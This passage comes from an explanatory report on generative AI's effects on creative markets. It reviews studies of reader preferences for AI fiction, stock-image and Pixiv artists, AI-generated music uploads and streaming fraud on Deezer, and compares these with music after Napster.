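The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than the percentages do. The general readers' 70 percent preference for the AI passage becomes 5.42, because the study divides the odds of choosing the AI passage (0.7/0.3) by the odds of choosing the human one (0.3/0.7). A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports larger percentages for the expert writers, who preferred the human passage in 83 percent of cases before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62 percent afterwards.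 In interviews, some of these writers said they lost confidence in their own taste when they learned they had preferred AI.

The experts' change of mind is striking, but the test favored the fine-tuned model. It had trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers had 20 samples. Both also received the content of the scene, so neither had to invent a plot. The test measured imitation, and a novelist who can't imitate Atwood may still write a good novel of her own.

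For self-published fiction, general readers' opinion of AI writing without fine-tuning probably matters more. They slightly preferred it to human writing, as did 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers in a *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. But AI books on Amazon are less popular than human-written ones, even among books by the same author. Readers who like a short AI passage may not stay interested for 300 pages. Reputation can also help a book attract readers, whereas participants in an experiment are given the passage to read.

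Fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, whereas the writers would have charged about $25,000. The $81 doesn't include turning disconnected passages into a book, which could be most of the work.

### What happens when readers know

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) changed the labels on texts to measure any preference readers have for human work, which blind tests can't detect. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. For 30 of the styles, 556 people chose whether Queneau's version or one by GPT-4 matched the style better. Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels and 61.5 percent with the labels swapped.

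Thirteen AI models that judged the same passages were much more biased than people. Their choices shifted by 34 percentage points between correct and swapped labels, compared with about 14 for people. A magazine that used a chatbot to rank stories would be wise to withhold information about who wrote them.

Other results depend on how noticeable the label is. In *Consumer Response to AI-Generated Books in a Pressured Market*, a study by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, about 1,100 American adults looked at sales pages for two books in their favourite genre, one marked as human-written and the other as AI-written. They preferred the book marked as human-written and said they would pay more for it, though the gap was smaller for nonfiction. The effort they thought the author had made best explained their preference.

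Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed each participant one story of about 200 words, with a human label, an AI label or none. Claude had written all the stories. Readers thought the story had taken 148 minutes to write if the label named a human and 6 minutes if it named an AI, but they rated it about equally. With only 254 people in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a small penalty for the AI label. The researchers excluded the one in seven original participants who could not correctly recall who the label said had written the story.

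Unlike these experiments, *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) measured whether readers would pay for a story. In the study, 654 Americans read the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of them thought Brown had written it, and the rest knew it was by AI. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of dull transcription work they would do for it. The researchers carried out these offers at randomly chosen prices.

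People who knew AI had written the story thought less of it, particularly its authenticity and literary merit. But they offered almost exactly as much money and time for the ending as the other participants did, and spent about as long reading. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them, labelling the story as AI-written made no significant difference to what they offered.

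This is good evidence that people don't always act on the preferences they state. But these readers were already halfway through a story and wanted to know what happened. A shopper who hasn't started either of two books might well choose the human-written one, as most people in the NIM study did. Amazon's customers usually can't make that choice because they see no label and, as Dibia points out, can only suspect that a book is AI-generated.

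### Skill, substitution and speed

None of these experiments took the AI away and found that people had become better writers, so none shows that it raises people's skill. Jo and Raghavan cite other research suggesting that people may do worse on their own after AI has helped them.

The results better fit the idea that AI replaces some skills. Drawing technique predicted less about an artist's second picture once AI could do the drawing, and students' verbal creativity stopped predicting the quality of their stories. The skill of choosing an idea seems to keep more of its value. People who planned their own stories produced more varied ones, and strong writers did better when they could lead.

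How much time AI saves depends on how much of its work people accept. Hosanagar and Ahn's students reported taking 36 percent less time with AI, although practice may explain some of that. In Jo and Raghavan's story task, where everyone could earn a bonus for good or original work, AI users took 18.6 minutes on average and the others took 20.6. The AI users probably used much of the time they saved on drafting to read and fix what the chatbot wrote.

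The longest stories in these experiments were 1,000 words, far shorter than a book, and the writers and readers were mostly students or paid participants. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier studies of variety for covering only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and users. Companies have since replaced nearly all the models with better ones. This may have changed the quality of the writing more than its sameness, since the stories written with GPT-5 mini were still too alike.

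The experiments also fixed the number of stories at one or two per participant, with or without AI, whereas AI has more than doubled the number of new books on Amazon. The experiments therefore support only part of the claim that AI lowers barriers. AI helps inexperienced people write a competent short piece, but it gives the same help to everyone else who wants to publish, and a newcomer whose story resembles other people's may find it harder to stand out.

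## Stock images and online illustration

Stock images offer better evidence of AI's effect on a whole market than stories or books do, because one large marketplace allowed AI-generated images in some subjects and kept them out of others. Experiments can isolate AI's effect on a single story, but not on a whole market. Book sales data cover a whole market, but AI books reached every part of Amazon's shop, so researchers have no AI-free section for comparison.

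Stock pictures are ready-made photographs and illustrations that businesses, bloggers and journalists license instead of commissioning their own. In December 2022 one stock-image marketplace announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The company still banned AI images that show real brands or are meant for news, because of copyright concerns.

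### Difference-in-differences

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. The sample contains about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

Suppose artists uploaded 40 tennis ball pictures a month before the change and 90 a month afterwards. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, perhaps because the site was attracting more artists. If uploads of Starbucks pictures grew from 40 to 45 a month over the same period without AI, then 45 is a reasonable guess at how many tennis ball pictures artists would have uploaded without it. The estimated effect of AI is the increase from 45 to 90, a doubling. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in another.

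Goldberg and Lam did this for all the search terms at once, in logarithms:

ln(images + 1) = search-term effect + month effect + β × (AI allowed)

They estimated β at 0.786 for the period after the policy took effect. Since e^0.786 is about 2.19, allowing AI raised the number of new images by 119 percent. They give 78 percent in their introduction, but they seem to have read β directly as a percentage, which is accurate only for small changes.

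The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. They moved together before the announcement, which supports that assumption. But photographers who stopped uploading pictures of open subjects, such as tennis balls, might have switched to brand subjects, such as Starbucks, which would widen the gap and exaggerate AI's effect. When Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to the brand subjects that looked least like the open ones, the estimated fall in uploads made without AI was about 13 percent, compared with 20 percent in the main analysis.

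### More pictures, fewer without AI

Goldberg presented newer estimates at Northwestern University in May 2026, and the abstract appears in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026). The table compares them with the 2025 figures, which were converted from the published coefficients.

| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
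| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |
| Measured quality of new images | +1% | +10% |

The gains in images, sales and quality were smaller in 2025, but the number of artists grew more. In both versions, non-AI work lost ground while the market as a whole grew.

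The 29 percent drop in artists working without AI includes people who switched to it, so fewer than 29 percent left the site. Those who carried on seem to have kept their sales up by uploading more. With 29 percent fewer artists and 15 percent fewer images, uploads per remaining artist are about 20 percent higher, and sales per artist are almost unchanged. Part of this increase in average uploads comes from who stopped, since people who upload very little are probably the most likely to give up.

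Many artists withdrew before they faced much competition. In the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, the number working without AI fell by 16 percent. Some may have expected to lose sales, and others may have objected to the policy. "How can we compete?" one artist wrote on a forum. A study covering only the period after AI images arrived would have missed most of this decline.

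### Did buyers get better pictures?

Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model trained on pictures from before the policy to predict from a picture's content whether it would sell. Given one picture that sold and one that did not, the model picks the one that sold about 72 percent of the time. They used it to score the new images. The average score rose by about 1 percent in the 2025 version of the paper and 10 percent in the 2026 version, a difference so large that they may have changed the measure between versions.

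A score like this mostly reflects how much a new picture resembles those that sold in the past. Stock buyers prefer pictures that nobody else has used, so a polished sunset that looks like hundreds of others could score well and still be of little use to them. This fits other findings in the 2026 abstract, where AI images were closely clustered in style and content, "potentially limiting the value of these images to the market".

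Pictures made without AI also scored slightly higher than before. In Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Goldberg's explanation was that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave". That is probably true on average, but a standard index of market concentration rose by more than a third among the non-AI sellers, so some of the artists who left must have had a sizable share of sales.

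Growth in total sales is the least certain result. The site shows whether an image has ever sold but not when, so Goldberg and Lam assumed every sale happened in the image's first month. When they spread sales over a more realistic period, the 2025 estimate of total growth fell from 48 percent to 13 percent. The loss for non-AI images hardly changed, at about 34 percent.

Most of the extra images did not sell. When the calculation uses counts instead of percentages, the average open subject gained about 53 images a month but only three or four sales. Sales of images made without AI fell by between three and four a month, so AI images must have accounted for about seven. By this rough count, half of AI artists' sales replaced sales of work made without AI, and the other half were additional.

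### Why the flood did not drive buyers away

In Goldberg and Lam's model, poor AI images can crowd the marketplace enough to make buyers leave. They found no sign that this happened, probably in part because of how the marketplace worked.

Buyers could see which images were made with AI and filter their search results accordingly. The company used its own detection tools and suspended artists who lied. Both people and software checked every upload and rejected poor or repetitive work. This must have been expensive, and one contributor wrote that the company had hired many moderators "to deal with the deluge of AI assets".

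Searching was also easier because a buyer can judge almost everything about a picture from a small preview and scroll past hundreds in minutes, whereas a reader may need several chapters to find out that a novel is bad. Stock buyers usually want a picture that fits their article and don't care who made it. The site charged the same price for every image, so AI artists could not undercut anyone, but buyers did not get cheaper pictures.

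Amazon does not show shoppers AI labels or have people review every book. The image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied applied all its rules together, so they could not tell which mattered most. For example, they could not compare similar subjects with and without labels.

Buyers with unusual needs seem to have gained the most. In subjects that had fewer than about 374 images before AI, the number of new images rose by around 160 percent and sales by 63 percent. In larger subjects, the increases were 85 and 35 percent. This difference fits Kommers and colleagues' argument about small audiences. Non-AI production also fell less in the small subjects, by 13 percent compared with 25 percent in the larger ones.

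### Illustrators on Pixiv

Stock artists sell to strangers, so Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, is a better place to see how generative AI affects artists who have fans. Many of these artists post pictures for free to attract people who will pay for a subscription, a commission or a printed book.

On October 3, 2022, the American company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 percent of new comics. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used that gap for another difference-in-differences study, with comic artists as the comparison group. It followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch.

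Comics were harder for AI because the generator worked partly at random. Two pictures made from identical instructions could show the same guitarist with different clothes and a different guitar. That doesn't matter in a single illustration, but a comic needs its characters to look the same in every panel.

After the launch, illustrators posted 10.1 percent less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. Fewer than one in 200 of them switched mainly to AI, too few to explain the drop. Illustrators who regularly linked to shops or paid subscriptions cut back more, by 14.3 percent, and the most prolific 1 percent cut back by about 15 percent. The less active half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that less experienced artists might have used AI for sketches or details, but had no data on this.

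The loss of attention was larger, with bookmarks per illustration falling by 28 to 32 percent relative to comics. Viewers bookmark a picture to add it to their own collection, and Pixiv records when they do. Some of the gap could come from viewers moving from illustrations to comics, which would raise bookmarks for comics and make the gap larger than the illustrators' actual loss.

To test whether AI pictures were responsible, Kim and colleagues divided the artwork by franchise, such as *Pokémon* or the video game *Genshin Impact*. For each one they calculated an "invasion index":

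index = monthly AI illustrations after the launch ÷ monthly illustrations before it

An index of 0.5 means that AI users add one picture for every two that artists used to post. Based on the trend across franchises, an illustration from a franchise with an index of 0.5 lost about 38 percent more of its bookmarks than one from a franchise with an index of 0.1. This is strong evidence that viewers' attention moved to AI pictures, because the study compares illustrations with comics about the same characters, and a fall in the popularity of *Pokémon*, for example, should affect both.

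The evidence that artists posted less is weaker. Uploads fell by only about 6 percent more at an index of 0.5 than at 0.1, and the trend could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Artists may have had other reasons to stop posting, including anger at AI companies. In earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite, photographers uploaded less after their pictures were used to train AI. Artists may also have kept drawing but shown their work only to paying subscribers, so a fall in uploads does not necessarily mean they made less art.

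Some illustrators tried to avoid competing with AI pictures. The 15 percent who worked in the areas most popular with AI users cut back on the descriptive tags common on AI pictures. Those who drew the franchises that attracted the most AI pictures began drawing characters from more franchises. Stock artists working without AI also moved into niches, according to the Ryan Institute abstract.

### Commissions and freelance work

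Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) found a more hopeful result for commissioned art in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, an early study of a leading Chinese platform where customers order artwork. After someone leaked an advanced image generator, anime pictures became much cheaper to make than other styles. Prices fell, but orders rose so much that total revenue increased. Individual artists may not have earned more, though, especially if newcomers with AI took many of the orders.

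Research on general freelance sites finds more harm to artists. A review in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports a 17 percent drop in job posts for creating images. It also cites Hui and colleagues, who found that freelancers in artistic work lost jobs and earnings, and that high-quality freelancers were affected too. The results from the stock site are therefore not enough to conclude that only weak artists lose out.

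Few professionals seem eager to adapt by using the tools. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 verified professional visual artists. Most strongly opposed using generative AI, and many faced pressure from clients, bosses or peers to use it. They overwhelmingly described its effects as negative, including more stress and fewer job opportunities. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of why artists refuse AI than of how many have lost work.

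### More new ideas, but a lower rate of them

Artists who adopt AI can make many more pictures, but the extra ones could be variations on old ideas. Zhou and Lee (2024) examined this in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* by comparing about 5,800 known AI users with other artists on a large art-sharing site. Adopters' output rose by 25 percent. After six months, their pictures earned a "favorite" from about 3 percent of views, up from 2 percent.

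Zhou and Lee scored the novelty of each picture's subject matter by how much it differed from that of other pictures. Adopters' average novelty fell, while the novelty of their most unusual pictures rose, though the rise was only marginally significant. For example, an artist who used to make four pictures scoring 3, 4, 5 and 6 might now make eight, with six scoring 3, one scoring 5 and one scoring 7. The average falls from 4.5 to 3.75, but the highest score rises from 6 to 7. In visual style, both average and peak novelty fell.

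A follow-up study supports the idea that AI users produce more new ideas because they make more pictures. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed about 31,000 artists from August 2021 to December 2023. They mapped the subjects of the artists' pictures and counted those on the outer edge, the ones least like anything else. AI users contributed about 2.2 percent more of these than similar artists who didn't use AI. When the researchers limited both groups to the same number of pictures, AI users contributed about 2.1 percent fewer.

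These results give some support to Waldfogel's lottery-ticket argument and show newcomers to the outer edge making a larger share of the pictures there. The most successful tenth of AI users made nearly 35 percent of their group's edge pictures before the tools arrived, but about 23 percent by late 2023. However, an unusual picture isn't necessarily a good one, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone valued the edge pictures.

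### Why images and books might differ

Artists produced or posted less non-AI work on both the stock site and Pixiv. On Amazon, by contrast, Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors kept up their output of books written without AI.

The most convincing explanation is that image generators became good enough sooner. In late 2022 they could already make single pictures that people wanted to buy or bookmark, but chatbots could not write a coherent novel. The comic artists on Pixiv support this explanation. They used the same site as the illustrators and often drew the same characters, but they were less affected because AI made comics badly. Novels are hard for AI in a similar way, since their characters and plot have to stay consistent for hundreds of pages.

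The time each work takes probably matters too. A discouraged illustrator can stop posting immediately, whereas a novelist who has written two-thirds of a book has good reason to finish it. But Reimers and Waldfogel's data run for three years after ChatGPT's release, long enough for many authors to finish what they were writing and stop, so delay could explain steady output in the first year better than in the third.

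Loyalty to named creators may protect novelists, because readers can get the next book in a series from only one person. Stock photographers have no such protection. Pixiv illustrators have followers but still lost many bookmarks, so loyalty can't be a complete defence. Much of their work is fan art, though, and someone looking for a picture of Pikachu may care more about the character than the artist.

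The image studies cover shorter periods, so they could have measured a temporary shock. Kim and colleagues used only six months of data after the launch, because Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI work in May 2023. There is some evidence from the stock site that the withdrawal lasts. In the 2025 version, which covers about 18 months after the announcement, the drop in artists working without AI grew from 16 percent in the first six months to 22 percent afterwards.

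The book study also lacks a comparison group without AI. If established authors would otherwise have written more, some crowding out could have occurred even though their output held steady.

Authors kept going even though they seem to have lost about as much per work as stock image makers. The 2026 figures for stock images imply that each new image made without AI sold about 15 percent less often. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that average launch revenue for novels with no AI text fell 17 percent, although AI may not have caused all of the fall. The samples are very different, but they suggest that authors were slower to respond.

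If weaker tools are what protected authors, that protection may not last, because AI novels' share of sales has grown quickly.

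## Recorded music: cheap distribution, then AI-generated songs

After 1999, recording and distributing a song became far cheaper, but people still had to write and sing it. More recently, tools such as Suno and Udio have begun turning short descriptions into finished songs with vocals. Comparing the two periods helps show how far the effects of cheap distribution can guide predictions about AI.

### The decline that critics expected

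In 1999 a program called Napster let people copy songs from each other's computers without paying, and record companies' revenue soon fell sharply. Waldfogel, writing for VoxEU about a dozen years later, put the drop at roughly a third. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) reports that revenue had fallen 70 percent worldwide since 1999. That figure looks too high for all recorded music and may cover only physical sales.

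The major labels warned that falling revenue would weaken the incentive to invest in new music. In *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), the entrepreneur Andrew Keen complained more broadly that there was too much free amateur work online and that it was ruining the businesses that paid for professional work, including record labels. If either was right, music released after 2000 should have been worse than what came before.

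### Three tests of music by year of release

Waldfogel checked this in three ways. First, he collected 88 English-language critics' lists, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums of all time, and counted how many of the listed works came out in each year from 1960 to 2010. The index he built from these counts peaks around 1970, stays low in the 1980s, rises and falls again in the 1990s, and is flat after 2000.

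The other two tests use radio play and sales. People play and buy a song less as it gets older, so Waldfogel estimated the normal decline with age and looked for years whose music held up unusually well:

ln(share of use) = age effect + release-year effect

One way to estimate the quality of a year's music is to compare its share of radio play with the share that songs of the same age normally get. If three-year-old songs normally get 5 percent, for example, and songs from 2003 got 7 percent in 2006, that would suggest 2003 was a better year than usual. Based on American radio play from 2004 to 2008, the estimated quality of music released after 2000 reached levels last seen in the 1970s. Sales data also suggested that quality rose after 2000, following two flat decades.

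Waldfogel's journal article on these tests, *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012), reports no evidence that quality fell. This is convincing evidence against the prediction of collapse, since none of the three tests shows one. The evidence that music improved is weaker. The radio data cover only five years, so Waldfogel did not see how much airplay songs from 2005 got after the age of three. He had to assume that their airplay would decline at the same rate as that of older songs, and a change in how quickly stations dropped songs could look like a change in quality.

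The tests also measure the total appeal of a year's music, not the quality of a typical song. The number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, according to Nielsen data that Aguiar and Waldfogel cite. If critics kept finding about as many great albums a year, the share of releases that were great must have fallen by about two-thirds.

The results also don't show that piracy was harmless. Revenue and costs fell at the same time, so music might have improved more if people had kept paying.

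### The hits that labels would have rejected

Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated what the tripling of releases was worth to listeners. The answer depends on which songs would never have come out at the old costs, and therefore on how well labels can predict success. Here is a simplified example, with sales in thousands:

| Song | Sales the label expects | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 3 |
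| C | 30 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 45 |
| E | 10 | 4 |
| F | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a label has six songs but can afford to release only two, and it chooses A and B. If costs fall and it releases all six, the four extra songs sell 52,000 copies, mostly because D is a surprise hit. With perfect foresight, the label would have chosen A and D, and the other four would have added only 10,000. That smaller gain is like the benefit of extra shelf space, which lets a shop add titles it already knows are less popular.

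Aguiar and Waldfogel applied this to real music by forecasting the popularity of songs released in 2011 from information available beforehand, such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the record label. The forecast explained about 32 percent of the variation in the songs' popularity in the United States. They then removed the 90,000 songs with the worst forecasts, two-thirds of that year's new songs, from a catalogue of more than 2 million. In their model, this reduced consumer surplus by $10.09 million, while removing the songs that proved least popular reduced it by only $0.51 million.

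The 20-fold difference depends little on how interchangeable songs are but heavily on how well labels can predict hits. If the forecast explained 43 percent of the variation instead of 32, it would be 7.6-fold. Labels can listen to a song before deciding, which the forecasting model could not do. Aguiar and Waldfogel partly allowed for this by including the label's identity, since the most promising artists tend to sign with the majors. Labels may still predict better than the model, which would make the surprises less valuable.

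The dollar amounts are also small. The estimated benefit is $10 million, or about $43 million if it includes the songs that cheaper distribution had made possible in earlier years. Even the larger figure is only about 0.6 percent of the $7 billion Americans spent on recorded music in 2011. Listeners already had so many other songs that losing some new ones would not have hurt them much.

The estimate leaves out the time listeners spend finding music. In the 2016 working-paper version, Aguiar and Waldfogel argue that this time may even have fallen, because an online service can try a new song on a few people who like similar music, while a radio station has to play it to thousands. They also point out that new artists and independent labels had a growing share of bestsellers, so listeners must have been finding them.

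They did not measure musicians' incomes either, but their model gives some indication of how much new songs dilute revenue. The average 2011 song brought in about $9,470 that year with all the new songs on sale, and about $10,520 with two-thirds of them removed at random. Tripling the number of new songs therefore reduced revenue per song by only about 10 percent, probably because new songs compete mostly with the enormous back catalogue. But the average includes the hits, and the least promising song could expect to earn only about $19, before the label and band split the money.

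### AI tracks on Deezer

The best public figures on AI songs come from Deezer, a French streaming service. In January 2025 it began checking new uploads for tracks made entirely by AI, using software that looks for faint traces music generators leave in the audio. By June 2026, AI tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column below is calculated from the other two.

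| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | about 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | about 75,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 95,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 95,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | |
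| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | |

The trade site Music Business Worldwide reported three of these figures, in *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*, *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer* and *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. The others come from Deezer's announcements of September 2025, November 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and from its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

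Apart from a dip in September 2025, the number of other tracks hardly changed. AI songs added to the usual supply, much as AI books did on Amazon. Some of the other tracks may be partly AI-made, since Deezer counts only fully generated ones. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives a worldwide figure for July 2026 covering any music that "used AI". That figure is lower than Deezer's share even though the category sounds broader, so the two counts probably cover different sets of releases.

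Deezer has sold its detection software to other companies since January 2026, so alarming figures are good for its business. It says the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If those rates are right, errors barely affect the daily counts. However, Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and the running total had passed 42 million by the end of August 2026. That implies almost 120,000 a day in 2026, but Deezer never reported a daily average above 90,000. Older AI tracks found already in its catalogue may explain the difference.

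### How much of the listening is real

AI-generated tracks make up a much smaller share of streams than of uploads on Deezer. The Guardian's *Up to 70% of streams of AI-generated music on Deezer are fraudulent* put their share of streams at 0.5 percent, when 20,000 such tracks were being uploaded each day. Deezer's 2026 announcements put it at 1 to 3 percent and reported that up to 85 percent of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, depending on the month.

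If AI tracks had 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those were fake, genuine listening to AI music was less than half a percent of all streams. The share could have been higher in months with less fraud. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists, which probably lowers the share, so the low share is poor evidence that listeners dislike AI songs.

At least two-thirds of the fraudulent streams on Deezer in 2025 went to music that was not AI-generated. Fraud made up 8 percent of all streams on the service. Even using the highest figures for AI tracks, they would account for about 2.6 of those 8 percentage points.

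### Royalties without an audience

Fraud pays because streaming services, like Kindle Unlimited, divide a shared pool of money according to use. Suppose a service has $7 million to pay out in a month, and its subscribers play a billion songs. Each play earns 0.7 cents. Someone then opens 1,000 accounts at $10 each and uses software to play their own songs 1,000 times a day on every account. That adds 30 million plays, which earn about $204,000 and cost $10,000 in subscriptions. Everyone else's pay falls by about 3 percent.

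The service would notice if all those plays went to one unknown song, but about 100 plays a day for each of 10,000 songs looks unremarkable. Before AI, a fraudster had to get hold of that many songs. Now a generator can supply them cheaply. The Next Web (2026) reports that one American pleaded guilty to an $8 million scheme of this kind.

Deezer does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, and describes the effect of AI on human artists' royalties on its service as "minimal". That may be true, but any fraud it misses still takes money from musicians and does not appear in its figures. The same announcement cites a study that Deezer took part in, done for CISAC, a body that represents songwriters' and composers' societies. According to the study, nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. Deezer's own data suggest a much smaller loss so far, since AI tracks could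 take at most about 3 percent of its royalty pool even if it caught no fraud.

### What the services removed

Since July 2026, Deezer's policy has been to delete AI tracks used for fraud and any that nobody has played for six months. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, went further and banned AI music in January 2026, according to *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026). Tidal has instead cut royalties, The Next Web reports.

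Spotify, the largest service, announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months. Its catalogue then held about 100 million tracks. The 75 million included duplicates and other spam as well as AI songs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Deezer's counts.

Since 2024 Spotify has also required a track to reach 1,000 plays in a year before its recording earns royalties. This makes it harder for fraudsters to spread fake plays thinly over a huge number of songs. But a real beginner whose song gets 900 plays in a year also earns nothing from the recording, although the royalties would have been only a few dollars.

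### Can listeners tell?

In 2025, Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one human song to 9,000 people in eight countries. Deezer reported that 97 percent could not tell the difference, meaning that only 3 percent identified all three songs correctly. That is worse than guessing, since someone who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right 12.5 percent of the time. This is probably because people assume a song is human unless something sounds wrong. Someone who randomly called four in five songs human would get all three right about 3 percent of the time. With only three songs, the result also depends a lot on the choice of songs.

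The follow-up *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 percent of the streaming users surveyed thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. It also reports that Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026.

These are different groups of people, and one track is a low threshold. If each newcomer had saved 420 songs and 1 in every 500 saved songs was AI-generated, about 57 percent of the newcomers would have at least one by chance. The finding is still good evidence that AI songs reach real people without their knowledge, since bots have little reason to move their playlists to a new service.

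In the same survey, 80 percent wanted labels on AI music and 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully generated tracks. Deezer planned to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes those tracks from search results. The number of people who turn it on will be better evidence of demand than the survey. The switch will not cover songs made with some help from AI, which are harder to detect, Deezer's chief executive told Reuters (*Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Many listeners seem to mind those songs less. Forty-five percent of respondents would accept a favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54 percent would object to a full track with little human involvement.

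### AI acts with an audience

Some AI-made acts have found listeners. In the summer of 2025, The Velvet Sundown, a supposed rock band, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its creators admitted it was a "synthetic music project". That November, "Walk My Walk" by the AI act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's US chart of country song downloads. The AI singer Xania Monet reached one of Billboard's radio charts the same autumn. A Mississippi poet makes Monet's songs by putting her own lyrics into Suno.

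These successes were smaller than they sound. Spotify counts anyone who plays a single song as a monthly listener, even if they hear it on a playlist and never look up the artist. So few people still buy downloads that about 3,000 sales put Breaking Rust at number one. The radio chart is better evidence of demand because programmers chose to play the song to large audiences. Monet also comes closest of the three to showing that AI can open creative work to more people, since the tool let someone who could write lyrics release finished songs.

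### The two changes compared

| | Cheap distribution after 1999 | AI-generated songs |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in supply | New releases tripled in eight years | Deezer's daily uploads rose by about 70 percent in 15 months |
| Share of listening | Newcomers and independents gained a growing share of bestsellers | 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams, many of them fake |
| New hits | Many from artists whom the major labels had passed over | A few early chart entries, mostly on small charts |
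| Payment | Mostly a price for each song or album | Mostly a shared pool divided by plays |

On this evidence, listeners valued a larger share of the music added by cheap distribution than of the music AI has added so far. But the comparison is unfair to AI in some ways. Aguiar and Waldfogel studied listeners more than a decade after Napster, while Deezer's figures cover less than two years and come from a service that avoids promoting AI songs.

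Comparing AI songs' half of uploads with their 3 percent of streams also exaggerates how poorly they do. Most listening is to older music, so new songs get only part of it. If a quarter of streams went to recent releases, 3 percent of all streams would be 12 percent of streams of new music. Many of those streams would still be fake, but the gap between AI's share of uploads and its share of listening would be much narrower.

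The number of uploads alone can't show harm. A track that nobody plays earns no royalties and takes up no listener's time, although the service has to store and check it. Musicians could be no worse off with ninety thousand such tracks uploaded a day, but they could lose a lot of money to a few thousand tracks that bots play constantly.

How people pay for music therefore matters more now than it did in the download era. A fraudster who bought his own 99-cent song lost money on every copy, because the shop kept part of the price. With a flat subscription, each extra play costs him almost nothing. Honest listening to AI songs also takes money from musicians under this system. When a subscriber replaces an hour of a pianist's recordings with AI piano music she likes just as well, she pays the same fee, but the pianist's share of the pool shrinks. Musicians who make background music for studying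 or sleeping probably have the most to lose, because their listeners often don't know or care who is playing.
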